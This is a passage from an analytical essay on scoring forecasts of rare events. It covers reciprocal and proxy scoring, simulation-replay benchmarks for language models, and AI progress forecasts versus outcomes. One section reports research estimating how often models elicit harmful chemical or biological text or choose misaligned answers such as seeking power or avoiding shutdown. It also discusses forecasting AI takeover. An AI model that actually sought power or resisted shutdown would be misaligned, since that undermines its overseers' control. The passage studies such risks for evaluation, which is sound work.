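|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored on real outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the main measure, which uses only the 50th percentile, reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring on real outcomes, and both clearly beat the control group. On the second measure, reciprocal scoring did somewhat worse than scoring on real outcomes (p = 0.03).

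That second result is hard to interpret. The measure adds up the squared distances between all five percentiles and the outcome, so it rewards narrow ranges even when forecasters should be uncertain. The group scored on real outcomes typically gave narrower ranges on eight of the ten questions and equally wide ones on the other two. Its advantage may therefore reflect greater confidence rather than better judgement. Anyone using reciprocal scoring for rare catastrophes would also need to know how it affects forecasts of unlikely outcomes, which this measure doesn't show.

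The experiment also didn't test two groups predicting each other. As Lehmann points out, participants were predicting superforecasters, whom the researchers scored on real outcomes. Participants probably assumed the superforecasters would be close to the truth, in which case the best way to predict them was to try to get the right answer. Two groups of equal skill, each paid only for matching the other, might behave differently.

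### Thirteen COVID-19 policies

In their second study, Karger and colleagues used reciprocal scoring on questions that nobody could ever resolve. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020. They then made the same estimate for each of 13 policies (11 single policies and two bundles), assuming the government adopted it immediately nationwide. For some of the policies, they also forecast deaths in 2021. The difference between the estimates with and without a policy gave its expected effect.

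The forecasters worked alone for four days and then discussed the questions within their teams for the rest of the two weeks. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020. They expected a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to have the largest effect, preventing more than 40,000 deaths that year. They expected a $20 billion vaccine prize to have the least effect.

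Karger and colleagues checked the rankings against later research. A study of 114 European regions also found that banning large gatherings was among the least effective measures, and that strict mask rules probably did more than closing schools and universities. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in their question was stricter than most that American states adopted. That may be true, but comparing forecasts about one policy with research on a weaker version tests the forecasts only loosely.

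The forecasts of deaths without any new policy are a better test because the real numbers are known. For 2020, the forecasters' median was about 280,000 and their 75th percentile was 333,000, but the United States reported nearly 379,000 deaths. For 2021, their median was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Their ranking of policies could still be right, since every effective policy would probably have saved more lives if there were more deaths to prevent. But the forecasters' reward depended on agreement between the teams, so it could not show them that their forecasts of deaths were much too low.

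Karger and colleagues also asked the participants in an anonymous survey whether they had been honest. Of the 19 who completed it, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their beliefs, by 15% on average. This eases the concern that experienced forecasters would deliberately manipulate their answers, although it relies on their own accounts.

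### Bayesian truth serum and proxy scoring

Reciprocal scoring belongs to a family of methods. The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. Each person answers a question and predicts how the others will answer it. People earn points for predicting accurately and for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted.

Suppose 30% of respondents say that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, while the group predicted on average that only 15% would. Those who said yes earn a bonus because their answer was more common than predicted. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others believe. Someone who expects a catastrophe will usually think more people share that view than others predict, and so will expect to earn the bonus by answering honestly.

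The method works only if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and differs only in the evidence they have seen since. Lehmann notes that respondents often start with very different beliefs. The method also needs many respondents, who must answer in categories such as yes and no rather than probabilities. Most experiments have told participants that honesty would maximise their reward, without explaining why. Lehmann concludes that telling people this makes them more honest, but that such experiments provide little evidence about the scoring itself.

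Proxy scoring rules are simpler. They score a forecast in the usual way, but replace the unknown outcome with a stand-in calculated from other people's forecasts. If the stand-in is y and a forecaster reports q, the expected Brier score is:

```
E[(q − y)²] = (q − E[y])² + Var(y)
```

Forecasters expect their best score when their report q equals the value they expect the stand-in y to have. They should therefore report their true belief p if they think the stand-in will equal p on average. Proxy scoring assumes that the stand-in is unbiased, though it can be noisy. Unlike the Bayesian truth serum, proxy scoring works directly with probabilities and requires no theory of how people formed their opinions.

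*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) reports that the inventors of proxy scoring recommend using an "extremised" average, one moved away from 50%, as the stand-in. They do this because averages of many forecasts tend to be too cautious, and they had evidence that the result was nearly unbiased on ordinary questions. But the adjustment can greatly change forecasts of rare events. For example, raising the odds to the power of 1.5 turns an average forecast of 3% into about 0.5%. With no record of past AI catastrophes, organisers couldn't check whether that made the stand-in better or worse.

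Lehmann treats reciprocal scoring as a variation on proxy scoring in which the proxy is the other group's median forecast. Lehmann's review describes a study of low-probability events by Atanasov and colleagues, in which forecasters were more accurate with proxy scoring than with no incentive, and about as accurate as with the Brier score. Even so, Lehmann concludes that the evidence for this family of methods is too weak to recommend them yet for science, policy or business.

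### When both groups are wrong

The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that two groups can earn excellent scores by making the same mistake. In Karger and colleagues' model, each forecaster's estimate is right on average. If every estimate is instead too low by the same amount, the average forecast is also too low by that amount, but the distances between forecasts, and therefore the prizes, stay the same. A forecaster who corrects the error will lose money because their forecast moves away from the others.

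Forecasters could easily predict one another's AI forecasts well even when those forecasts are poor. The median XPT superforecaster gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did reach it. Two groups of such forecasters could have predicted each other's answers to that question almost perfectly. Recruiting people with good forecasting records may not help, because they can have the same habits, read the same sources and rely on the same base rates.

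The first experiment doesn't answer this objection, because all its questions resolved within weeks. People had good reason to think superforecasters would do well on oil prices and vaccination counts, where forecasters receive regular feedback. Nobody has comparable evidence about forecasts of human extinction. The experiment shows that rewarding agreement with a reliable group can make people forecast more carefully, but not that the group will be reliable on a new kind of question.

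Karger and colleagues reply that a good record makes bias less likely, since superforecasters were well calibrated on many kinds of question, including questions about the results of simulations of complex social systems. In their later paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues concede that predicting opinions is less solid than predicting outcomes. They call reciprocal scores a "silver standard" and would trust them only if they are shown to reduce random variation in forecasts, reduce bias, or predict things that people can check.

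The first of these is a weak test, because two groups can agree closely and consistently on the wrong number. The third is much better. To support it, Karger and colleagues propose "shadowing", in which organisers pair every long-term question with a second one about the other group's median forecast. Forecasters would be scored on the second question within days and on the first when it resolved. If people who predict the other group well are also more accurate about events five or ten years away, we will have more reason to trust their reciprocal scores on later events. Researchers could try this with the XPT's questions for 2030, since its participants also predicted one another's forecasts.

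The case for using the method on existential risk doesn't require it to be very accurate. Without it, organisers can't promptly reward someone for working hard on a question about 2100. They can also use it for judgements that will never have a right answer, such as which warning signs to watch, which explanations are most insightful and which policies to fund. Karger and colleagues argue that even modest improvements, useful for planning only one to five years ahead, could save an enormous number of lives in expectation.

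This is a good argument for experimenting with the method, but a weaker one for acting on its results. Paying people to think harder should help if they have relevant knowledge they wouldn't otherwise use. Karger and colleagues say the method should work where there is hidden wisdom in the crowd. We don't know whether the crowd has any about AI takeover, and we can't find out from a reciprocal score.

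### A share of the panel reported as a probability

A dispute in November 2025 showed how easily people can confuse a forecast of opinions with a forecast of events. The Forecasting Research Institute had given the experts on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, an effective collaborator in the moderate one, and able to match or surpass the best humans at most kinds of work in the rapid one. The experts had to forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the best match for AI progress.

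The average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) first reported this figure as the probability that the world would most closely resemble that scenario. Readers objected that the question was about a share of the panel, and the researchers had corrected the report by early December.

The two quantities can be very different. Let p be an expert's probability of rapid progress. Suppose the expert thinks that a share a of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a share b will choose it otherwise. The expected share is:

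```
share = p × a + (1 − p) × b
```

The share equals p if the panel will be unanimous and correct, so that a is 100% and b is 0%. But if the expert thinks some panelists will see rapid progress whether or not it happens, so that a is 90% and b is 20%, an answer of 23% implies a probability of only about 4%. If the expert thinks the panel will be slow to recognise rapid progress, so that a is 60% and b is 0%, the same answer implies about 38%. An expert could also be certain about what will happen by 2030 and still answer 23%, because they expect the panel to disagree about how to describe it.

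The wording probably confused some participants too. At least one later said he had given his own probability of the scenario, so the published average may mix answers to two different questions, which correcting the report couldn't separate.

The researchers sensibly asked about the panel because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and a survey will at least produce a number for scoring the forecasts. The survey's respondents will also know more than the groups in reciprocal scoring, because they will have seen what happened. But Murphy and colleagues plan to encourage honest answers with a reward that depends on other panelists' answers, and they are considering reciprocal scoring as one way to do this. Panelists could then have a financial reason to choose the scenario they expect others to choose.

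The same caution applies to any reciprocal forecast of extinction. A forecaster who predicts that the other group's median will be 1% may privately think that group is wrong and put the probability at 10%. Organisers can ask for both numbers, as Karger and colleagues' shadowing proposal would, and publish them separately. They could reward the prediction of the median immediately, but they could not check the private belief as quickly.

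## Rerunning simulated worlds and AI models to make rare events countable

History happens only once, so a forecast that gives an event a 2% chance can be checked against only one outcome. Researchers can rerun a computer simulation many times from the same starting point with different random numbers. If the event happens in 20 of 1,000 runs, they know its probability was about 2% and can compare the forecast with that number.

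In 2017 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, proposed using this idea to test human forecasters. Its programme, *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, dealt with judgements about what would have happened if circumstances had been different. Analysts make such judgements whenever they draw lessons from a failure, but they can't rerun real history to check them. IARPA therefore had hundreds of people forecast events in complex simulations. In one design, forecasters read reports of computer-played matches of the strategy game Civilization, and the organisers could rerun the matches.

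### Three worlds, replayed a thousand times

Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, gave a similar task to 24 language models. They paused a simulation partway through and wrote a report on the state and history of its world. The models read the report and forecast what would happen next. Lee and colleagues then reran the simulation 1,000 times from the pause and counted how often each event occurred. In an earlier version, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used only one of the simulators and scored each forecast against a single hidden continuation.

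| Simulator | What it simulates | Worlds | Paused at | Last forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropolis | A city with no mayor, from the open-source release of SimCity | 15 cities | Game years 20 and 30 | 10 game years later |
| Freeciv | Five computer-controlled civilizations competing on one map | 8 games | Turn 60 | Turn 210 |
| Starsim | An epidemic among 5,000 people | 4 epidemics | Day 20 | Day 60 |

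Micropolis is the most useful of the three for rare events because it has random disasters. The questions included whether a nuclear plant would melt down, a train would crash, or a monster would attack the city at least twice. Lee and colleagues asked 25 questions at each pause for each of four dates, or 3,000 in all. They called an event rare if it happened in at least one replay but no more than 5% of them, and 940 of the questions were about rare events.

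A thousand replays measure a probability of 1.5% to within about 0.4 percentage points either way (one standard error), but they are much less informative about smaller probabilities. An event with a true probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 90% chance of never happening in 1,000 replays, and Lee and colleagues excluded the 826 questions with no occurrences from the rare-event set. More replays would fix this with little computation. One ten-year Micropolis replay takes about 0.11 seconds on a single processor core, so 100,000 replays would take about three hours, and a 1-in-10,000 event should happen about ten times in them.

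### Excess scores

Even a forecaster who knows the true probability q gets an imperfect average score, because chance decides the outcome. The excess score subtracts that forecaster's average score from the average score of a forecast f. For the Brier score, the difference is (f − q)².

For rare events, Lee and colleagues used excess bits, which do the same for the log score. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(q‖f) with logarithms to base 2, so one bit of evidence doubles the odds. Suppose an event happened in 1.5% of replays and a model had said 15%:

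```
D = 0.015 × log₂(0.015/0.15) + 0.985 × log₂(0.985/0.85)
  = −0.0498 + 0.2095
  = 0.160 bits
```

Without replays, an evaluator would need about 27 independent outcomes to favour the true probability over this forecast by 20 to 1, and about 170 if the forecast had been 5%. The table gives the excess scores of several forecasts for the same event.

| Forecast, when the truth is 1.5% | Excess bits | Excess Brier |
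|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.039 | 0.0002 |
| 0.3% | 0.018 | 0.0001 |
| 1.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.025 | 0.0012 |
| 15% | 0.160 | 0.0182 |
| 30% | 0.421 | 0.0812 |

Lee and colleagues treat any forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%, so a model that says zero loses little even when the event is possible.

### Every model overestimated the rare events

In Micropolis, the rare events had an average probability of 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models generally overestimated the probabilities by less. The models also overestimated the probabilities in Freeciv's 300 rare-event questions, which covered events such as civil wars and the elimination of a civilization.

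| | Micropolis | Freeciv |
|---|---|---|
| Average true probability | 1.5% | 2% |
| Models' average forecasts | 5–30% | 13–34% |
| Excess bits, best to worst model | 0.048–0.599 | 0.151–0.704 |
| Excess bits, base rate from other worlds | 0.124 | 0.268 |
| Models that beat this base rate | 16 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Excess bits, always saying 5% | 0.035 | 0.030 |
| Models that beat always saying 5% | 0 | 0 |

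No model beat a constant forecast of 5%, but the comparison is unfair to the models. Lee and colleagues chose these questions because their probabilities were at most 5%. The constant forecast uses that fact, so it is never more than five percentage points off. The models received the rare events mixed with likelier ones and had to distinguish between them.

A forecaster who always said 0% would also have done well. Based on the range and average of the true probabilities in the set, that forecaster would have lost at most about 0.063 bits per question in Micropolis, a smaller loss than 22 of the 24 models had. When a set contains only rare events, anyone who gives low probabilities will score well, whether or not they can recognise a rare event.

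Selecting the questions this way can make a sensible forecaster look biased. Suppose the best forecast anyone could make from the report alone is 10% for each of 100 events, but hidden details of the simulation make the true probability 3% for half of them and 17% for the other half. The rare-event set would include only the first half, where the 10% forecast is more than three times too high. This is a milder version of the forecaster's dilemma. Lee and colleagues don't select questions by what happened in any one run, but they do select them by the probability that the models are trying to estimate.

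The effect seems to be large in Freeciv. The base rate there is the average probability of the same kind of question in the other games, so calculating it takes no judgement. On the rare-event questions it averaged 17%, close to the models' 21%, although the true average was 2%. Much of the models' apparent overestimation could therefore come from how the questions were chosen.

In Freeciv, the models also had trouble telling rare events from common ones. On questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, their forecasts averaged 31% when the true average was 50%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score of all 24 models on rare events and the third worst on these mid-range questions, because its forecasts were generally low. Micropolis provides better evidence of a problem specific to small probabilities. On its mid-range questions, some models gave forecasts that were too high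 on average and others too low, and 17 of the 24 beat the base rate.

The size of the bias depended on how Lee and colleagues prompted the models. In a separate test with eight models and five of the cities, forecasts of rare events were 15 percentage points too high on average when each prompt contained one question, and 7 points too high when it contained 50. GPT-5 Mini answered about a quarter of the single questions with exactly 65%, the example figure in the instructions. The main results also come from models on their lowest available reasoning settings. It would therefore be a mistake to use a model's average error on this benchmark to correct its forecast of an AI catastrophe.

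### Conditional forecasts that someone can score

In a simulation, researchers can pick out the replays in which a proxy event happened and count how often a catastrophe followed. This lets them score estimates of how likely the catastrophe is if the proxy event happens, which nobody can do with proxy questions about the real world.

Lee and colleagues tested how models update their forecasts, using 400 pairs of facts and questions in Freeciv. They asked a model for a forecast, revealed one fact about the next 30 turns, such as that a certain civilization would lose at least three cities, and asked again. When a fact changed the true probability by more than five percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time.

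Even so, the news didn't make the models' forecasts more accurate on average, because they often changed them by the wrong amount. Only 7 of the 24 models improved overall. They did worst when the news and the question were about the same quantity, for example when they were told that a civilization had lost three cities and had to forecast how many it would have later. On those questions, 23 of the 24 models would have done better to keep their first forecasts.

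Their starting forecasts were a bigger problem than their updates. Their average excess Brier score after the news was 0.119, while a forecaster who knew the true probability without the news and then ignored the news would have scored 0.015. If people have the same difficulty, organisers who use proxy questions should worry at least as much about participants' initial estimates of catastrophe as about how they would revise them.

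A conditional forecast is different from a forecast of what an action would cause. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. The answer may be yes because a bad economy helped them win. With a saved game, researchers can change exactly one thing and run it again to test what that change causes.

The epidemic simulator provided a test of this kind. In the slowest-spreading epidemic, 431 of the 5,000 people had caught the disease by day 20. In the median replay, another 1,669 caught it by day 40. That number fell to 863 when Lee and colleagues vaccinated a quarter of the population on day 21, to 388 when they vaccinated half, and to 55 when they vaccinated 90%. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. But without vaccination, only 7 of 24 beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used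 only the numbers in the report, so the other 17 didn't make full use of the information they were given.

### Rerunning the AI system itself

For some AI risks, researchers can rerun the AI system itself instead of a simulated world. A developer might test a language model on 1,000 queries before release and then receive billions. If one query in 100,000 leads to dangerous behaviour, a test of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing no such query. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate the risk of dangerous behaviour using small tests in which nothing has gone wrong.

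Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal 999,999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues call the chance of the harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. For an answer with one exact wording, they can calculate this chance, however small, from the model's word probabilities. A test query can therefore provide information about a failure that has never occurred. Seismologists can't get similar information from a quiet fault, because they can't measure how close it came to breaking.

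Most of the risk usually comes from the few worst queries, and a larger sample will contain worse ones. To estimate how much worse, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score and assume that, among high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score follows a straight line:

```
score:  ψ = −ln(−ln p)
ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b
```

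The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line to shares too small to appear in the test. The second formula has the same form as the Gutenberg–Richter law, with the score in place of an earthquake's magnitude.

Suppose the worst query in 100 typically has a one in 10⁸ chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10⁶ chance. The exponent has gone from 8 to 6, so it has shrunk to three-quarters of its size. On a straight line it shrinks by the same proportion with every further tenfold increase:

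| Number of queries | Exponent | Chance for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. Just as the average of many independent numbers tends towards a bell curve, the largest of them tends, under fairly general conditions, towards one of three other families of curves. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces the straight line. The theory doesn't show that language models belong to this family, which Jones and colleagues chose partly by analogy with the regular way that models' errors shrink during training. It also doesn't show that a test of a few hundred queries reaches far enough into the tail for the line to be straight, so the case for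 the method depends on how well it works in practice.

### How large the errors were

Jones and colleagues used a language model to help write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They treated random samples of 100 to 1,000 queries as the test and much larger samples as real use, so they could compare each forecast with the measured result. Their baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, while their own method fits a line to only the highest scores.

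In another experiment, they wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions giving a model various jobs and personalities. They then measured how likely the model was to choose the misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions, such as one that involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The table converts their reported average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors. An error of a factor of ten means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

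| Forecast | Straight-line method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of a given harmful sentence in 10,000–90,000 queries | 50 | 240 |
| Share of queries that make a harmful keyword likely | 6–7 | 2,000–11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence in 10,000–500,000 answers | 20 | 330 |
| Highest chance of a misaligned choice, if the test had none above 50% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Share of instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 | 13,000 |

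An average error of a factor of 50 is large, but 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very bad ones must have raised the average. Errors also shrank with larger tests, averaging a factor of about 20 for the same task with 1,000 test queries. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. The straight-line method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

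Calculating the chance of one exact sentence misses the many other ways a model can give away the same information. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a keyword. Their forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of only about 1.5, and they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any query would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers. This method is more realistic, but it takes a lot of computation, and 500 samples are too few to learn much about a query that fails once in a million tries.

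The forecasts were less impressive as a guide to decisions. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap model that could write many attacks and an expensive one that could write fewer. Choices based on the forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was better more often. They were right 79% of the time when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

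None of these experiments extrapolated by more than about a factor of 1,000. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a factor of a million, and over that range small errors in the line change the forecast a lot. In the example above, the exponent shrinks to 75% of its size at each step, which gives the worst query in a billion a 9% chance of producing the behaviour. If the exponent shrank to 70% of its size at each step, that chance would be 20%, and if it shrank to 80%, the chance would be 3%.

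Jones and colleagues also assumed that the test queries came from the same source as the real ones. They note that attackers may change their queries in response to the model and users may try it in new settings. Within those limits, the method measures a relationship between common small failures and rare large ones, which is part of what a testing centre for AI forecasts would lack. The method applies to one model and one kind of query. An AI takeover would also depend on what other systems and people did, and nobody can reset and rerun them.

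### From simulated worlds to the real one

Lee and colleagues tested whether one of their simulation results also held in real data. In Freeciv, the models had forecast ranges for quantities such as the number of cities a civilization would capture. The true value should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile at most a quarter of the time, but for forecasts 150 turns ahead it exceeded the models' 75th percentile in 56% of replays. Lee and colleagues then gave 28 models data from the early weeks of measles outbreaks in US states between 1928 and 1962. For forecasts 20 weeks ahead, the number of cases exceeded the models' 75th percentile 82% of the time.

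The match is suggestive, but it doesn't show that results about rare events carry over. It concerns the upper part of the range for ordinary quantities, where the models' forecasts were too low, while their forecasts for rare events were too high. Lee and colleagues also used each full season's data to select large outbreaks and to start the forecasts before the peak, so a forecaster who didn't know this would naturally expect fewer cases than followed. They noticed the error while checking several parts of the models' ranges, after a different hypothesis had failed.

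They also compared the models' overall rankings with those on three tests that use real events. The rank correlation was 0.90 with a test run by Metaculus and 0.86 with one based on prediction-market questions, but only 0.37 with ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's own test. More capable models tend to do better on all of these tests, and after controlling for general capability, none of the three correlations was statistically distinguishable from zero.

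The number of replays can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. A thousand replays of a city measure its probabilities precisely, but they cover only one city. All the benchmark's results come from 27 worlds, and its 940 rare-event questions in Micropolis come from 15 cities that obey the same rules. If a model is wrong about how fires start in Micropolis, it will make the same mistake in all 15 cities.

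A deeper difference is that a simulation has fixed rules, which are built into the program that measures the probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that advanced AI will be easy to control, which would make a takeover practically impossible, and a 10% chance that it will be hard to control, which would make a takeover 50% likely. Their forecast is 5%. If researchers could replay the real world, they would find a probability of either about 0% or about 50%. The 5% would look wrong either way, even if it was the best forecast anyone could make with the evidence available. Replays measure only the uncertainty that comes from chance, while disagreements about AI takeover are mostly about what the rules are.

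Researchers could also test that kind of uncertainty by building many worlds with different hidden rules and scoring forecasters across all of them. As a step in this direction, Lee and colleagues suggest withholding some of a simulator's rules to see whether models can work them out. The designers would still choose the possible rules, so a forecaster could do well by guessing how designers think.

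Organisers could also give the same reports to people whose forecasts of AI catastrophe are already on record. A sceptic who says 0.1% and a worried forecaster who says 20% could each answer several hundred questions about meltdowns and civil wars, mixed with more likely events. Large errors would be a reason to discount that person's other small probabilities, as in a pool of real forecasts. A good result would show that they can assign small probabilities accurately when they know how a simulated world works, but not whether they understand the real world.

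## What goes wrong when the process being forecast changes

In September 2026 an AI system solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Mathematicians had previously solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. Several groups had given dates or probabilities for this event, so we can check how well they forecast something AI had never done.

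The earliest of these forecasts comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a survey of researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, dates the survey to December 2024. The median respondent expected AI to solve an unsolved maths problem, such as a Millennium problem, around 2054.

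In 2025 LEAP's organisers asked their panel for the probability, by 2027, 2030 and 2040, that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics". AI's help would count as substantial if five specialists agreed that its part was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without AI. Murphy and colleagues report a median of 60% for 2040, but a quarter of the experts said less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%.

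| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem such as a Millennium problem | Median year about 2054 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially helps | 20.4% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2025 | The same | 20.5% by 2030 |
| Dan Mayland, a superforecaster | The same | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |
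| Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI | AI solves a Millennium problem | 7% by December 2027 |
| Top human and AI forecasters, summer 2026 | AI solves a Millennium problem in 2026 | 5% |

Mayland, who also works on LEAP, explained his numbers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He noted that the seven problems were about a hundred years old on average and that only one had been solved. AI's rising scores on maths tests suggested faster progress, but he didn't know how relevant they were. A remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, influenced his forecast most. Hassabis said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half away from solving one of the problems.

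Mayland's historical figures amount to one solution in roughly 700 problem-years. Six problems remained, and two of them were solved in the autumn of 2026. At the historical rate, the chance of at least one solution in a given year was a little under 1%, and the chance of two or more was about 1 in 27,000.

### Two proofs in one autumn

On 8 September, OpenAI released a proof by one of its internal systems in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. The system proved that such a flow can break down by developing a singularity in finite time. OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize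 Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem.

OpenAI's staff set the model to work on all six open Millennium Prize problems on 1 September, and the agents ran for about 88 hours, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

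On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) reports that Alpöge found it "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs had accepted it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists some of these checks, which covered all 175,187 modules.

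### What the forecasts cost

If an event happens, a 5% forecast of it loses log₂(1/0.05), or 4.3 bits, and a 20% forecast loses 2.3 bits. The two-bit gap corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 in favour of the 20% forecast.

Applying that ratio to LEAP's 20% and the summer forecasters' 5% would be unfair because LEAP's deadline was four years later. If the chance were the same every year, LEAP's 20.4% over about five years would be 4.5% a year, or about 6% by the end of 2026. The researchers' median of 2054 would imply about 4.5% by then. On this assumption, all three groups gave the event roughly a 5% chance by the end of 2026 and lost between 4.1 and 4.5 bits. The summer forecasters had only about half a year left, so their 5% implied a much higher yearly rate than the earlier forecasts.

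The official scores may be quite different. Mayland pointed out that the Clay Institute recognises a solution only after it has been published in a qualifying outlet for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it. A proof from September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028, so LEAP's question for 2027 should resolve as "no". Mayland, who forecast 2%, will then lose only 0.03 bits, even though AI solved a problem more than a year before the deadline. He had lowered his forecast because of the rule, and was right to do so given how the question would be resolved. The Poincaré conjecture took seven years to go from publication to recognition. If these proofs take as long, the 2030 question will also resolve as "no", and people who thought AI would fail will get the best scores.

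Some people did expect rapid progress. In May 2026, after AI disproved a well-known conjecture about distances between points, a mathematician wrote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that AI mathematics was probably not about to plateau. He or she expected AI to soon solve many problems that nobody could easily dismiss as easier than they had looked. This prediction turned out to be right, but it had no numerical probability or date, so nobody can score it against the 5%.

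### The rest of the record on AI progress

The Millennium forecasts were not an isolated miss. The table compares other forecasts, most of them from LEAP, with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 75% by 2030 (experts) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard section (programming problems) | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 (experts) | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
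| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Economic growth and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

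The programming result was less dramatic than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, which was the experts' median forecast for 2030. A reader replied that the test had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2's five included only two that AI had not already solved. But Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, so the experts' forecast was still much too low.

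AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey in which forecasters did better. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people answered it. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. The median was also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

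The FrontierMath forecast might have been much worse if the survey had closed earlier. When the survey opened, the best score was 2%. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, this was already above the median pre-announcement forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered later gave much higher forecasts.

Not everyone underestimated progress. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario of very fast progress, and according to Todd, the real world has moved 70–90% as quickly. Yet even their revenue figure was too low. They had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The scenario followed the course of events they thought most likely, though their median dates for advanced AI were later. Todd found AI company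 leaders a little too optimistic, and thinks that someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

### One surprise or several

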